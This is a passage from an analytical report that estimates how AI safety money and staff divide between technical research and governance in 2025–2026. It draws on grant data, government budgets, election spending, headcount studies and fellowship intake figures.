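So governance is still ahead if every mixed grant counts as technical work, though only by a small margin. In that case the "unclear" grants could put technical work ahead, but it seems very unlikely that all of them and all of the mixed grants were for technical work.

SFF recommended $8.83 million of the money as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. If recipients had claimed none of the pledges, governance's share would have been 79%, so the pledges make little difference to the split.

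The result could also reflect the tastes of a few people. SFF asks panels of "recommenders" to estimate how valuable more money would be for each applicant. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts. The system favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so one recommender can have a large effect. For example, nearly all of MIRI's grant came from one of the three panels.

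All three panels gave most of their governance and technical money to governance: 81% from the main panel, 79% from the panel that focused on freedom, and 72% from the one that focused on fairness. The fund also makes some grants using an average of all the recommenders' estimates, and governance received only 54% of that money, mainly because FAR AI did well. The preference for governance therefore doesn't depend on one panel, though all three chose from the same applicants and spent money from the same donor, Tallinn, whose own priorities include liability laws and speed limits for AI development.

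The 2026 round was much larger, at $63.13 million across 115 grants. A second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation finances Coefficient Giving, funded $29.03 million of it, or 46%. The 2025 split reflects only grants Tallinn funded, so it might not hold for 2026.

Lightcone Commons uses a similar process and also has money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz. It expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. It had not published its grants by November 2026, but if it does, they can be classified in the same way.

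### The smaller funders

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which JueYan Zhang founded in 2023, aims to fund time-sensitive work quickly. It had made more than 150 grants by November 2026, but few are public. Its account on the crowdfunding site Manifund shows 17 grants worth $1.75 million in 2025, about an eighth of its estimated giving that year.

Manifund (2026) also runs Trace, a database that tries to fill such gaps. Trace tags grants by cause, but it can't yet show reliably how each funder divides its money. AI assigned most of the tags, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. For funders that don't report their donations, the totals are guesses. For Zhang's fund, Trace estimates $47 million in total giving but has individual records for only 9% of it.

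Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, made 27 AI safety grants worth $10 million in 2025 and may give about twice as much in 2026. It supports academic research, so most of this money presumably goes to technical work. Both it and Zhang's fund have also given undisclosed amounts to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which now has over £27 million for alignment research.

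Manifund moved about $6 million in 2025 through 144 grants, an average of roughly $42,000. Part of the money goes through "regrantors", people who each get a budget to give away as they see fit. The split between technical and governance work therefore depends on who the regrantors are and which projects they hear about. According to Manifund, four regrantors gave a total of $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and an event venue.

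Grants of this size can still affect where much larger sums go later. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a technical research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund (2026) gives this favorable example in an appeal for regranting money, and Timaeus might have found funding elsewhere. But large funders can only make large grants to groups that exist, so small funders have some influence on whether technical or governance work can absorb more money in a few years.

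The Long-Term Future Fund played this role for longer than anyone else on the list. From 2017 until it closed in 2026, it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. About 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, so it was not wholly independent. By 2025 it had become very small. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it gave $4.3 million to AI safety in 2023, compared with the bulletin's figure of $1.2 million for 2025.

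Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. It has not announced how much it will give to technical safety or to governance. It plans to publish quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause area, including the grants it keeps private, and expects to publish the first before the end of 2026. It would then be one of the few funders whose split outsiders could learn without sorting the grants themselves.

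### How much could they change the overall balance?

In 2025 these funders probably offset the slight technical lean of Coefficient Giving, which gave at least 47% of its combined technical and governance money to governance. Adding SFF's grants raises that share to 49%. The effect is small because SFF's governance grants totaled about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving's governance team gave.

If the group's whole $157 million had followed SFF's pattern, with 42% for governance, 13% for technical research and the rest for other things, governance's overall share would be about 54%, as a rough estimate. That is probably too high, since Schmidt Sciences at least is mainly technical and SFF's donor has a particular interest in restricting AI. Governance's share would be 31% if every dollar from the group had gone to technical work and 65% if every dollar had gone to governance. The smaller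 funders together therefore gave enough to determine which side received more, but not enough to make either side's share negligible.

Other private funders could affect the split more in 2026 if they come close to their targets. Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and SFF together expect to give about $464 million. If half of that went to governance, it would equal Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants to Resolution and Redwood Research combined. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million could offset that governance funding if most of it went to model safety, or have little effect on the split if most went to biological and cyber defenses.

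These funders are not fully independent of Coefficient Giving, however. Moskovitz's $29 million for the SFF round comes from the same fortune as most of Coefficient Giving's money, and is almost as much as SFF gave in all of 2025. Different people chose the grants, so the split may well differ from Coefficient Giving's. But if Moskovitz decided to give less to AI safety, both SFF and Coefficient Giving would have less to spend.

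## What do government, company and political money change?

Governance received about 49% of the money that Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave to technical and governance work in 2025. Including other kinds of money could change that share by ten percentage points or more. Investors and AI companies pay mostly for technical work, while political donors pay only for governance. Including government institutes could move the share either way, because they do technical testing to inform policy.

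The table below adds one source at a time to the 2025 grants. The amounts range from an official budget to a guess, so the table is only a guide to which sources matter most.

| Money added to the 2025 grants | Amount per year | Governance's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| UK AI Security Institute, counted as technical | $83 million | 39% |
| UK AI Security Institute, counted as governance | $83 million | 59% |
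| Investment in startups, averaged over three years | $90 million | 38% |
| Safety research inside AI companies, per 100 researchers | $100 million (a guess) | 37% |
| The main political group for AI safeguards, at its 2026 level | $100 million | 61% |

### Government institutes

The 2026 dataset of AI safety grants and events lists about $339 million from eight government bodies:

| Body | Amount | What it covers |
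|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million | £100 million for the institute and the taskforce it grew out of, plus the Alignment Project |
| ARIA, a UK research agency | $74 million | A research program called Safeguarded AI |
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 million | Five years of funding |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million | Research on safe learning systems |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7 million | Four years of funding |
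| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million | Evaluations |
| DARPA, a US military research agency | $10 million | Research on robustness |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 million | Evaluations |

Many of these are announced budgets, and some cover several years. Canada's comes to about $7 million a year and Australia's to about $5 million. A little of the money is private. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million toward the National Science Foundation's program, and OpenAI provided part of the Alignment Project's money.

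Official plans give much larger sums for the UK institute. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allotted it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four years. The total is £306 million, or about $383 million at the dataset's exchange rate, more than the dataset lists for all eight bodies. The department calls its figures a guide and says the later money is for maintaining current operations. So the UK's spending will stay roughly flat while private grants grow very fast.

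The same plan is less useful for checking the dataset's figure for ARIA, because it gives only the agency's whole budget, £184 million in 2025/26. The £59 million behind the dataset's figure is equal to about a third of that budget, but it is for a program that runs for several years. Most of ARIA's money goes to other subjects, so only the program should count.

Philanthropy has probably provided more money than governments since 2023, although the dataset's compiler concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around that year. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to its AI safety portfolio across 2024 and 2025, about one and a half times what the dataset lists for all governments in all years. The compiler compared full government budgets with an incomplete list of private grants.

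The institutes' money is harder to classify as technical or governance. The UK institute exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. But it is known mostly for technical work. In December 2025 it reported that AI systems were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts do lab work they could not have done before.

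The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from the defense and aerospace trade group ADS. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack fits that focus, and it is still technical work for a government purpose. The institute also opened a fund for researchers and nonprofits worldwide in March 2025, according to DSIT, so some of its budget will also appear as income for the groups it supports.

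The dataset isn't consistent about where it puts the institutes. It files the UK taskforce under field-building, which it groups with governance. It files the Canadian, Australian, US and EU money under evaluations, which it groups with technical safety. These bodies do similar work, so it makes more sense to put them all on the same side. The next table shows the effect, counting ARIA, the Alignment Project, the National Science Foundation and DARPA as technical throughout:

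| How to count the institutes | Technical | Governance and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| As the dataset does | $214 million (63%) | $125 million (37%) |
| All as technical | $339 million (100%) | $0 |
| All as governance | $138 million (41%) | $201 million (59%) |

Reclassifying the UK taskforce as technical shifts $125 million, or 16% of all the grants and budgets itemized in the dataset. Reclassifying the other four as governance shifts $76 million, or 10%.

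The UK institute affects the split for a single year far more than the others do. Its 2025/26 budget is more than half of what Coefficient Giving's governance team gave in 2025. Governance's share of the 2025 total is 39% or 59%, depending on how one counts that budget, which is a bigger difference than any of the doubtful SFF grants could make.

### Investors

Investors have put about $268 million into startups that work on AI safety and security, according to the same dataset. It covers five companies:

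| Company | Disclosed investment | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $108.5 million | Security for AI systems |
| Goodfire | $50 million | Interpretability |
| HiddenLayer | $50 million | Security for AI systems |
| Gray Swan | $40 million | Security and evaluations |
| Lakera | $20 million | Security for AI systems |

All five do technical work, but only Goodfire, with 19% of the money, works mainly on interpretability. The others mostly help customers protect their AI systems from attacks or misuse. Protecting a bank's chatbot, for example, is useful but doesn't necessarily reduce the risk that people lose control of a highly capable system.

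A better reason to keep this money separate from grants is that investors expect a return, so a startup has to spend some of what it raises on sales and on products that people will pay for. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, bought Protect AI for $634.5 million, but that money went to the owners and is a poor measure of how much research Protect AI did.

Governance work has no obvious equivalent to investment in technical work, since it usually has no product to sell. Counting investment alongside grants would therefore make technical work look much better funded, even if donors' priorities hadn't changed.

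### AI companies

The leading AI developers probably spend more on technical safety than most private funders, but they don't seem to publish the amounts. The closest thing to a public figure is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. It didn't give a dollar value for the promise, but for a company with $1 billion of computing, a fifth would be worth $200 million, more than Coefficient Giving gave to technical research in 2025.

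Another way to estimate spending is from the number of safety researchers. If each researcher at these companies costs $1 million a year, including pay, shares and computing, every 100 cost $100 million a year. The true cost could easily be half or double that. Even at half, a few hundred researchers would cost about as much as Coefficient Giving's technical grants.

Safety research is also hard to separate from ordinary product development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers help train it, began as safety research and is now a standard way to make commercial models useful. Counting all of that work as safety would make the companies' share very large, but excluding it entirely would leave out a method that came from the field.

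Much less is known about what the companies spend on policy staff, but they must disclose their spending on federal lobbying. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million. At that rate, they would spend about $11.5 million in a year, roughly the cost of a dozen researchers under the assumption above. Only part of this lobbying is AI safety work. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

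Total spending on AI lobbying is far larger. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Much of that money presumably went to protecting the companies' business interests, so the total doesn't belong in AI safety's governance budget.

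Companies may give outside groups more for governance than for technical work, the reverse of how they spend in-house. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. The known gifts for technical work are smaller. They include $7.5 million from OpenAI for the Alignment Project and $9.2 million from the AI Safety Fund, which is run by the companies' joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. But all these gifts are small compared with any plausible estimate of in-house research spending, so counting company money would still shift the total toward technical work.

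### Election money

Two networks of political groups did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Public First launched a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards.

The Leading the Future and Public First networks both use super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Each network also has a nonprofit arm that doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future's is Build American AI, and Public First's is Public First Action.

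The table uses the networks' own claims and the FEC records collected on two pages of the writer Molly White's Citation Needed tracker, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Raised by its super PACs, in the tracker | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
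| Spent on federal races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Number of races | 50 | 14 |
| Largest single effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

The tracker's $80.8 million total probably counts $5 million twice. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future's main PAC gave $5 million each to its two party-specific PACs and its nonprofit arm. One of those PACs, Think Big, reported receiving $5.5 million, and the tracker adds that to what the main PAC raised. Without the transfer, the total is about $76 million. Leading the Future (2026) reported to the FEC that its main PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, which supports the lower total.

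The filings still fall more than $60 million short of the $140 million that the network claimed in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone straight to the nonprofit arm, and some may have been pledges. The tracker's list of donations is clearly incomplete for Public First, whose super PACs spent $10 million more than the list shows them raising.

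AI-focused super PACs had spent $79 million on House and Senate races by election day, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The two networks account for about $61 million of this, so smaller groups, some of them on the safety side, spent around $18 million. In late June, Fortune (2026) reported that "pro-safety" groups had already spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million from "pro-innovation" groups. Total spending in favor of safeguards was therefore between about $28 million and $41 million, where the upper figure assumes that all the smaller groups were on that side.

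The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June and lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). More than half of what Public First's super PACs spent on federal races went to Bores's campaign.

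Many of the ads had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad from Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Such ads count as governance spending only because the donors hope to influence how Congress regulates AI.

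### Which political money counts as AI safety?

Leading the Future's money shouldn't count as AI safety funding, since the network opposes much of what AI safety groups want. It would count as governance spending, though, if that meant all money aimed at AI rules. Adding the network's $140 million, Public First Action's money and the $130 million in lobbying fees to the 2025 grants would raise governance's share to about three quarters, but that share would mostly reflect how much the industry cares about regulation.

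Two published totals include money from both Public First's side and Leading the Future's, so neither measures safety funding or the opposition to it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the two largest networks raised more than $200 million.

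Public First Action's funding is the part that most clearly belongs in the governance total. The group said it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then and gave another $20 million in July, which would bring the group's total to over $100 million, or about 70% of what Coefficient Giving's governance team gave in 2025.

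Some of this money is not for elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred its gift from being used to influence federal elections, though reporters had at first expected it to pay for campaign ads. Anthropic (2026) later said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the ban also covered state and local elections. Some of the company's employees did give to the super PACs, contributing about $3.2 million, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

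Grant databases miss nearly all of this money. They mainly record what foundations give to charities, and US charities can't campaign for or against candidates. A donor who wants to affect an election has to give to a political committee or to a nonprofit like Public First Action. Committee donations appear in FEC records, while gifts to the nonprofit may not appear anywhere unless the donor announces them. Public First Action also passes some of its money to its own super PACs, so adding its $80 million to their $12.9 million would count some money twice.

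The federal figures also leave out spending on state elections, where AI super PACs on both sides were active (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). These races matter because states have passed several of the main US laws on AI safety. But this spending rises and falls with the election calendar, so governance's share could look unusually high in 2026 and drop in 2027 without any change in what foundations fund.

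## How many people work on each side?

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, mostly governance, according to Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese had earlier estimated about 300 and 100 for 2022. If both estimates are right, technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew fivefold, and the ratio between them fell from 3:1 to 1.2:1.

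Governance's share of staff has probably grown, but by less than the difference between the two estimates. About a third of the rise in non-technical staff comes from organizations that already existed in 2022 but weren't on the earlier list. The 2025 estimate also seems to leave out most of the safety staff at AI companies, and counting them could bring the ratio of technical to non-technical staff back above 2 to 1.

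### How McAleese counted

McAleese counts staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount spread over several people. McAleese looked for AI safety organizations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites. The staff numbers come from team pages, LinkedIn and each organization's published work, and McAleese calls the final figure for each organization "an intuitive guess". For non-technical organizations that work only partly on AI safety, McAleese also guessed what fraction of the staff to count.

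The first version, from September 2025, had 70 technical entries, with 620 FTEs at groups that were still active, and 45 non-technical entries, with 489 FTEs. McAleese later revised the totals to 604 and 500. The technical total matches the revised list of technical groups. The non-technical total covers 49 organizations, but the published list still has the original 45, which add up to 489. The totals 604 and 489 are therefore better for checking individual entries.

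A few large entries make up much of each side:

| Technical | FTEs | Non-technical | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | European AI Office | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | Centre for the Governance of AI | 40 |
| METR | 31 | UK AI Security Institute | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
| Apart Research | 30 | CSET | 20 |
| Goodfire | 29 | Epoch AI | 20 |

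PauseAI, a campaign group, also has 20 on the non-technical side. More than half of the technical groups have five FTEs or fewer.

"Non-technical" is broader than governance. It includes Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for both kinds of work, and a group that supports whistleblowers. The technical side includes organizations that mainly do field-building, such as MATS. Some organizations have staff on both sides. Epoch AI, for example, has 5 technical FTEs and 20 non-technical ones, although all 25 work on forecasting.

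McAleese also fitted growth curves to the data for 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fits the technical side best, with FTEs growing 21% a year. A straight line fits the non-technical side well, and McAleese puts its growth at about 30% a year.

These curves are a poor guide to how many people worked in the field in the past, because they assume that every organization has always had its current staff. They mostly reflect when today's organizations started. For instance, the technical curve counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, the year the company began. It gives about 50 technical FTEs for 2015, but someone who was in the field then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

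### Mistakes and omissions

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley raised the most basic objection, pointing out that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organizations. Many academics do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety group. McAleese agreed and suggested adding an "other" category for them. The researcher also put the center's technical staff at about 18, while McAleese's list had 10.

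The non-technical estimates also include some overcounts. The Leverhulme Centre at the University of Cambridge studies many questions about AI, ethics and society. Someone who works there estimated that only about a quarter of its 25 FTEs were relevant to the risks of highly advanced AI, and expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. McAleese agreed that some of the guesses were too high and offered to lower the Leverhulme figure.

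The list's coverage of Chinese groups is less complete on the technical side. It includes one Chinese technical group, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, and four Chinese non-technical organizations, with 35 FTEs in total. It seems unlikely that China has more than three times as many people in AI safety governance as in technical research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* notes that academic work on AI safety in China is growing.

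The list also leaves out some important governance groups, including RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, both of which have received large grants. It lists the AI Policy Institute as having one FTE, although that group was one of the three largest governance recipients in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

Another 2025 count suggests that, together, these omissions are substantial. Someone at a US advocacy group used websites and LinkedIn pages to count about 203 FTE researchers and 56 FTE advocates in US AI governance, or 258 in total, excluding government employees and Epoch AI. The comparable US organizations on McAleese's list have only about 150 FTEs.

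The US count uses a list of names that isn't public and that includes people who wouldn't say they work on AI safety. Its author was also arguing that the field had too many researchers and too few advocates, which is more a reason to doubt the split between those two groups than the total.

The two counts mostly give similar sizes for individual organizations. Epoch AI has 22 staff in one and 25 in the other, and Apollo Research, which runs evaluations, has 20 and 19. The counts differ more in which organizations they include and whether they class them as technical or governance. The US count cites Apollo as an example of a British group doing governance research, while McAleese lists it as technical.

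### Correcting the 2025 ratio

Fixing a few entries shows how much the ratio depends on them. The first version listed Apart Research, a technical research group, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese replaced these with one entry of 30. (The first total was also 4 too low, so the correction took off 16 instead of 20.) The other two steps below aren't in McAleese's published list:

| Step | Technical | Non-technical | Ratio |
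|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 620 | 489 | 1.27 to 1 |
| Count Apart Research once | 604 | 489 | 1.24 to 1 |
| Cut the Leverhulme Centre from 25 to 6 | 604 | 470 | 1.29 to 1 |
| Leave out the European AI Office | 604 | 420 | 1.44 to 1 |

The European AI Office arguably doesn't belong in the count because it implements the EU's AI Act, which covers much more than catastrophic risks. But removing all 50 FTEs is probably too strict, since the Office also pays for safety evaluations. A similar question applies to the UK and US institutes, but leaving them out as well wouldn't change the ratio.

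The Leverhulme and European AI Office corrections are also somewhat arbitrary. They reduce the non-technical count for being too broad, but nobody has checked the technical count in the same way. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, for example, has 20 FTEs on the list, and some of its work may be just as far from the risks of highly advanced AI. A fair summary is that technical staff on the list outnumbered non-technical staff by 1.2 or 1.4 to 1.

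Governance therefore had 41% to 45% of the people on the list, less than its 49% share of the 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is surprising because technical work spends more on computing, which should make governance's share of the people larger than its share of the money.

This is partly because grants don't pay for everyone on the list. Excluding staff at AI companies and the UK, US and EU government bodies leaves 463 technical and 365 non-technical FTEs, so governance's share is 44%. The remaining gap is small compared with the errors in both figures. The largest technical grants also came in 2026, after McAleese's count.

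### Staff at AI companies

Company staff could change the ratio more than any of these corrections. McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The published non-technical list has 10 each for OpenAI and DeepMind and none for Anthropic.

Several readers thought these numbers were too low, and one believed that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese counted only teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability, identifying them partly from what each company published. This left out people who do safety work some of the time, and McAleese acknowledged that there could be many.

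A Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), gives a much higher figure. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the count is roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. The summary also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

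The 373 figure is more than three times McAleese's total for the same companies, 105 including policy staff. Much of the difference may come from the definition of safety work. According to Mentat, the column doesn't define a safety role, so the count could include people who handle abuse by users or work on policy. Growth could also explain some of the difference, since the column came out six months after McAleese's first version.

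Arb Research similarly found that safety teams make up less than 5% of employees at each of five large AI companies. But it estimated that more than 500 FTEs across the industry work on what it calls iterative alignment, or training a model to give better outputs. These people are mostly on the teams that prepare models for release. Whether to count them as safety staff is largely the same question as whether to count reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety spending.

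The next table starts from the corrected ratio and makes one change at a time:

| Change | Technical | Non-technical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 420 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Count three evaluation groups as governance | 504 | 520 | 1.0 to 1 |
| Leave out three field-building groups and Open Philanthropy | 556 | 405 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Use the higher count for US governance | 604 | About 530 | 1.1 to 1 |
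| Use the Bloomberg count for companies, all as technical | 892 | 400 | 2.2 to 1 |

The three evaluation groups (METR, Apollo Research and the technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute) have 100 FTEs in total. Counting them as governance instead of technical would erase the technical lead, so classifying evaluations is as much of a problem for headcounts as for grants. The classification of the field-building groups (MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety) hardly affects the comparison.

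The row for companies counts all 373 people as technical, which may make the ratio too high. If a quarter of them worked on policy or similar tasks, the ratio would be about 1.6 to 1. The ratio could also be too low, because the row leaves out most of the 500 or more people in Arb Research's estimate. Technical work probably has a clear lead once company staff are included, but the size of that lead depends on a definition that the companies haven't published.

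### Did governance staff really grow fivefold?

The fivefold figure comes from rounded totals. The 2022 list had 277 technical and 86 non-technical FTEs, so the unrounded growth is slightly higher, at 2.2-fold and 5.7-fold. The 2022 estimates were very uncertain, with ranges of 99 to 558 technical and 41 to 203 non-technical FTEs.

Comparing the two lists entry by entry shows where the growth came from:

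| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 total | 277 | 86 |
| Organizations named on the 2022 list, in 2022 | 197 | 76 |
| The same organizations in 2025 | 223 | 166 |
| Organizations that existed by 2022 but weren't named then | 143 | 128 |
| Organizations founded since 2022 | 238 | 195 |
| 2025 total | 604 | 489 |

(The rest of the 2022 totals, 80 technical and 10 non-technical FTEs, was for people outside the named organizations.)

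The 128 non-technical FTEs in the fourth row mainly reflect a wider search. Of the 45 non-technical organizations on the 2025 list, 25 already existed by 2022, but the earlier list named only 12 of them. Three of those it left out, the Future Society, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, together account for 48 FTEs.

One way to correct for this is to add the missing organizations to the 2022 totals. Their size in 2022 is unknown, so there are two simple cases:

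| Size of the missing organizations in 2022 | Technical growth | Non-technical growth | Ratio in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 2.2-fold | 5.7-fold | 3.2 to 1 |
| Half their 2025 size | 1.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.3 to 1 |
| Same as in 2025 | 1.4-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.0 to 1 |

The number of non-technical staff therefore probably doubled or tripled. The ratio of technical to non-technical staff still shifted toward governance, falling from a little over 2 to 1 in 2022 to between 1.2 and 1.4 to 1 in 2025. The correction may slightly overcount technical staff, since the 80 people outside the named organizations already included some participants in programs such as MATS.

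Even this may overstate the shift. The non-technical organizations on both lists grew from 76 to 166 FTEs, but 21 of the 90 extra FTEs are at the Leverhulme Centre, where the 2025 figure is probably much too high. The technical organizations on both lists grew only 13%, partly because a few had closed. The lists also show the Berkeley center shrinking from 25 to 10 FTEs and OpenAI's technical safety staff from 20 to 15. The researcher who works at the Berkeley center says its figure is wrong, and the OpenAI figure looks doubtful given reports of about 200 safety staff.

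The standard for inclusion may have loosened too. In 2022 a reader argued that the true non-technical number was about 55, because only a few people at broad institutes such as CSET focused on AI safety. CSET has 10 FTEs in the 2022 list and 20 in the 2025 list. A stricter standard would lower the non-technical figure for both years, but probably by more in 2025, because that list has many more broad institutes.

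Most of the 195 non-technical FTEs at new organizations are real growth, but a few are at older groups that changed direction. MIRI, for example, dates from 2000, but its 5 non-technical FTEs count as new because it moved from technical research to advocacy. Three government bodies, the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, have 85 of the 195 FTEs, or 44%. Much of the growth in governance staff therefore came from government hiring and would have happened whatever private funders did.

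### Other estimates for 2022

Another estimate from late 2022 also came to about 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, and put about three quarters of them in technical research. It looks like good confirmation of McAleese's 300 and 100, but it is an average of three methods that disagreed widely about the split:

| Method | Technical | Governance and strategy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
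| Staff listed in a database of AI safety organizations | 196 | 151 | 1.3 to 1 |
| A count that included more academics | 580 | 100 | 5.8 to 1 |
| McAleese's figures, slightly reclassified | 267 | 81 | 3.3 to 1 |

The third method isn't independent of McAleese's list. Of the other two, one gives a higher figure than the list and one a lower figure. Including more academics makes the most difference, roughly doubling the technical figure but barely changing the governance figure. McAleese's 2025 list includes several university groups on the technical side but probably still misses many researchers whose departments don't describe their work as AI safety.

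The same estimate includes about 800 people in supporting roles such as operations, in addition to the 400, with an interval from almost none to more than 2,000. It doesn't divide these 800 between technical and governance work.

As a separate check on growth, McAleese reports how many researchers list "AI governance" as a tag on their profiles on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. The number rose nearly sevenfold, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. But researchers choose their own tags, and many who use this one study privacy, bias or other topics that most of the field places outside AI safety. The rise is better evidence that AI governance became a popular academic subject than that AI safety organizations hired five times as many people for it. McAleese doesn't give a similar count for a technical tag such as "AI alignment", which would make the two sides easier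 to compare.

### Are there figures for 2026?

Nobody seems to have published a headcount for 2026 that separates technical and governance work. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an 80,000 Hours article, estimates that "only a few thousand people" are working on the most important challenges from AI. That is well above McAleese's 1,100, but it covers a wider set of problems, including the use of AI to seize power, so the two numbers don't show how much the field grew between 2025 and 2026.

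If the growth rates from McAleese's curves held for another year, the revised totals of 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs would have grown to about 730 and 650 by September 2026. This forecast is weak because the rates depend on the assumption that organizations never change size, and because funding grew much faster than 20% or 30% in 2026. Some of the largest new grants went to groups that are hiring, including Resolution and Epoch AI. Hiring takes time, so the 2026 money probably won't affect headcounts until 2027 or later.

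Job advertisements could give an earlier sign, but the available figures don't separate safety roles. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles grew within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Safety staff could therefore become a smaller share of these companies even while their number rises, so a count of people would be more useful than the percentages most reports give.

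## Where do training programs send people?

Fellowships and courses probably bring more people into technical research than into governance. MATS, the best-known technical program, offered places to 126 people for summer 2026. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) hosted 81 fellows in all of 2025, and the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in US policy jobs, had 35 in its 2026 cohort. Published placement rates don't show clearly whether policy graduates have more trouble finding work, because each program counts something different.

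### Technical fellowships

MATS pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about three months. MATS says it offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, and housing in summer 2026. The first cohort had five people. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4% to 7% of applicants, according to Coefficient Giving.

MATS is still growing. It accepted 77 people for winter 2024–25 and moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026. Three cohorts the size of the summer 2026 one would total almost 380 people a year.

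The best evidence on how MATS divides its places is MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which covers the summer 2026 cohort. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows add up to more than the total:

| Track chosen | Applicants | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
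| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

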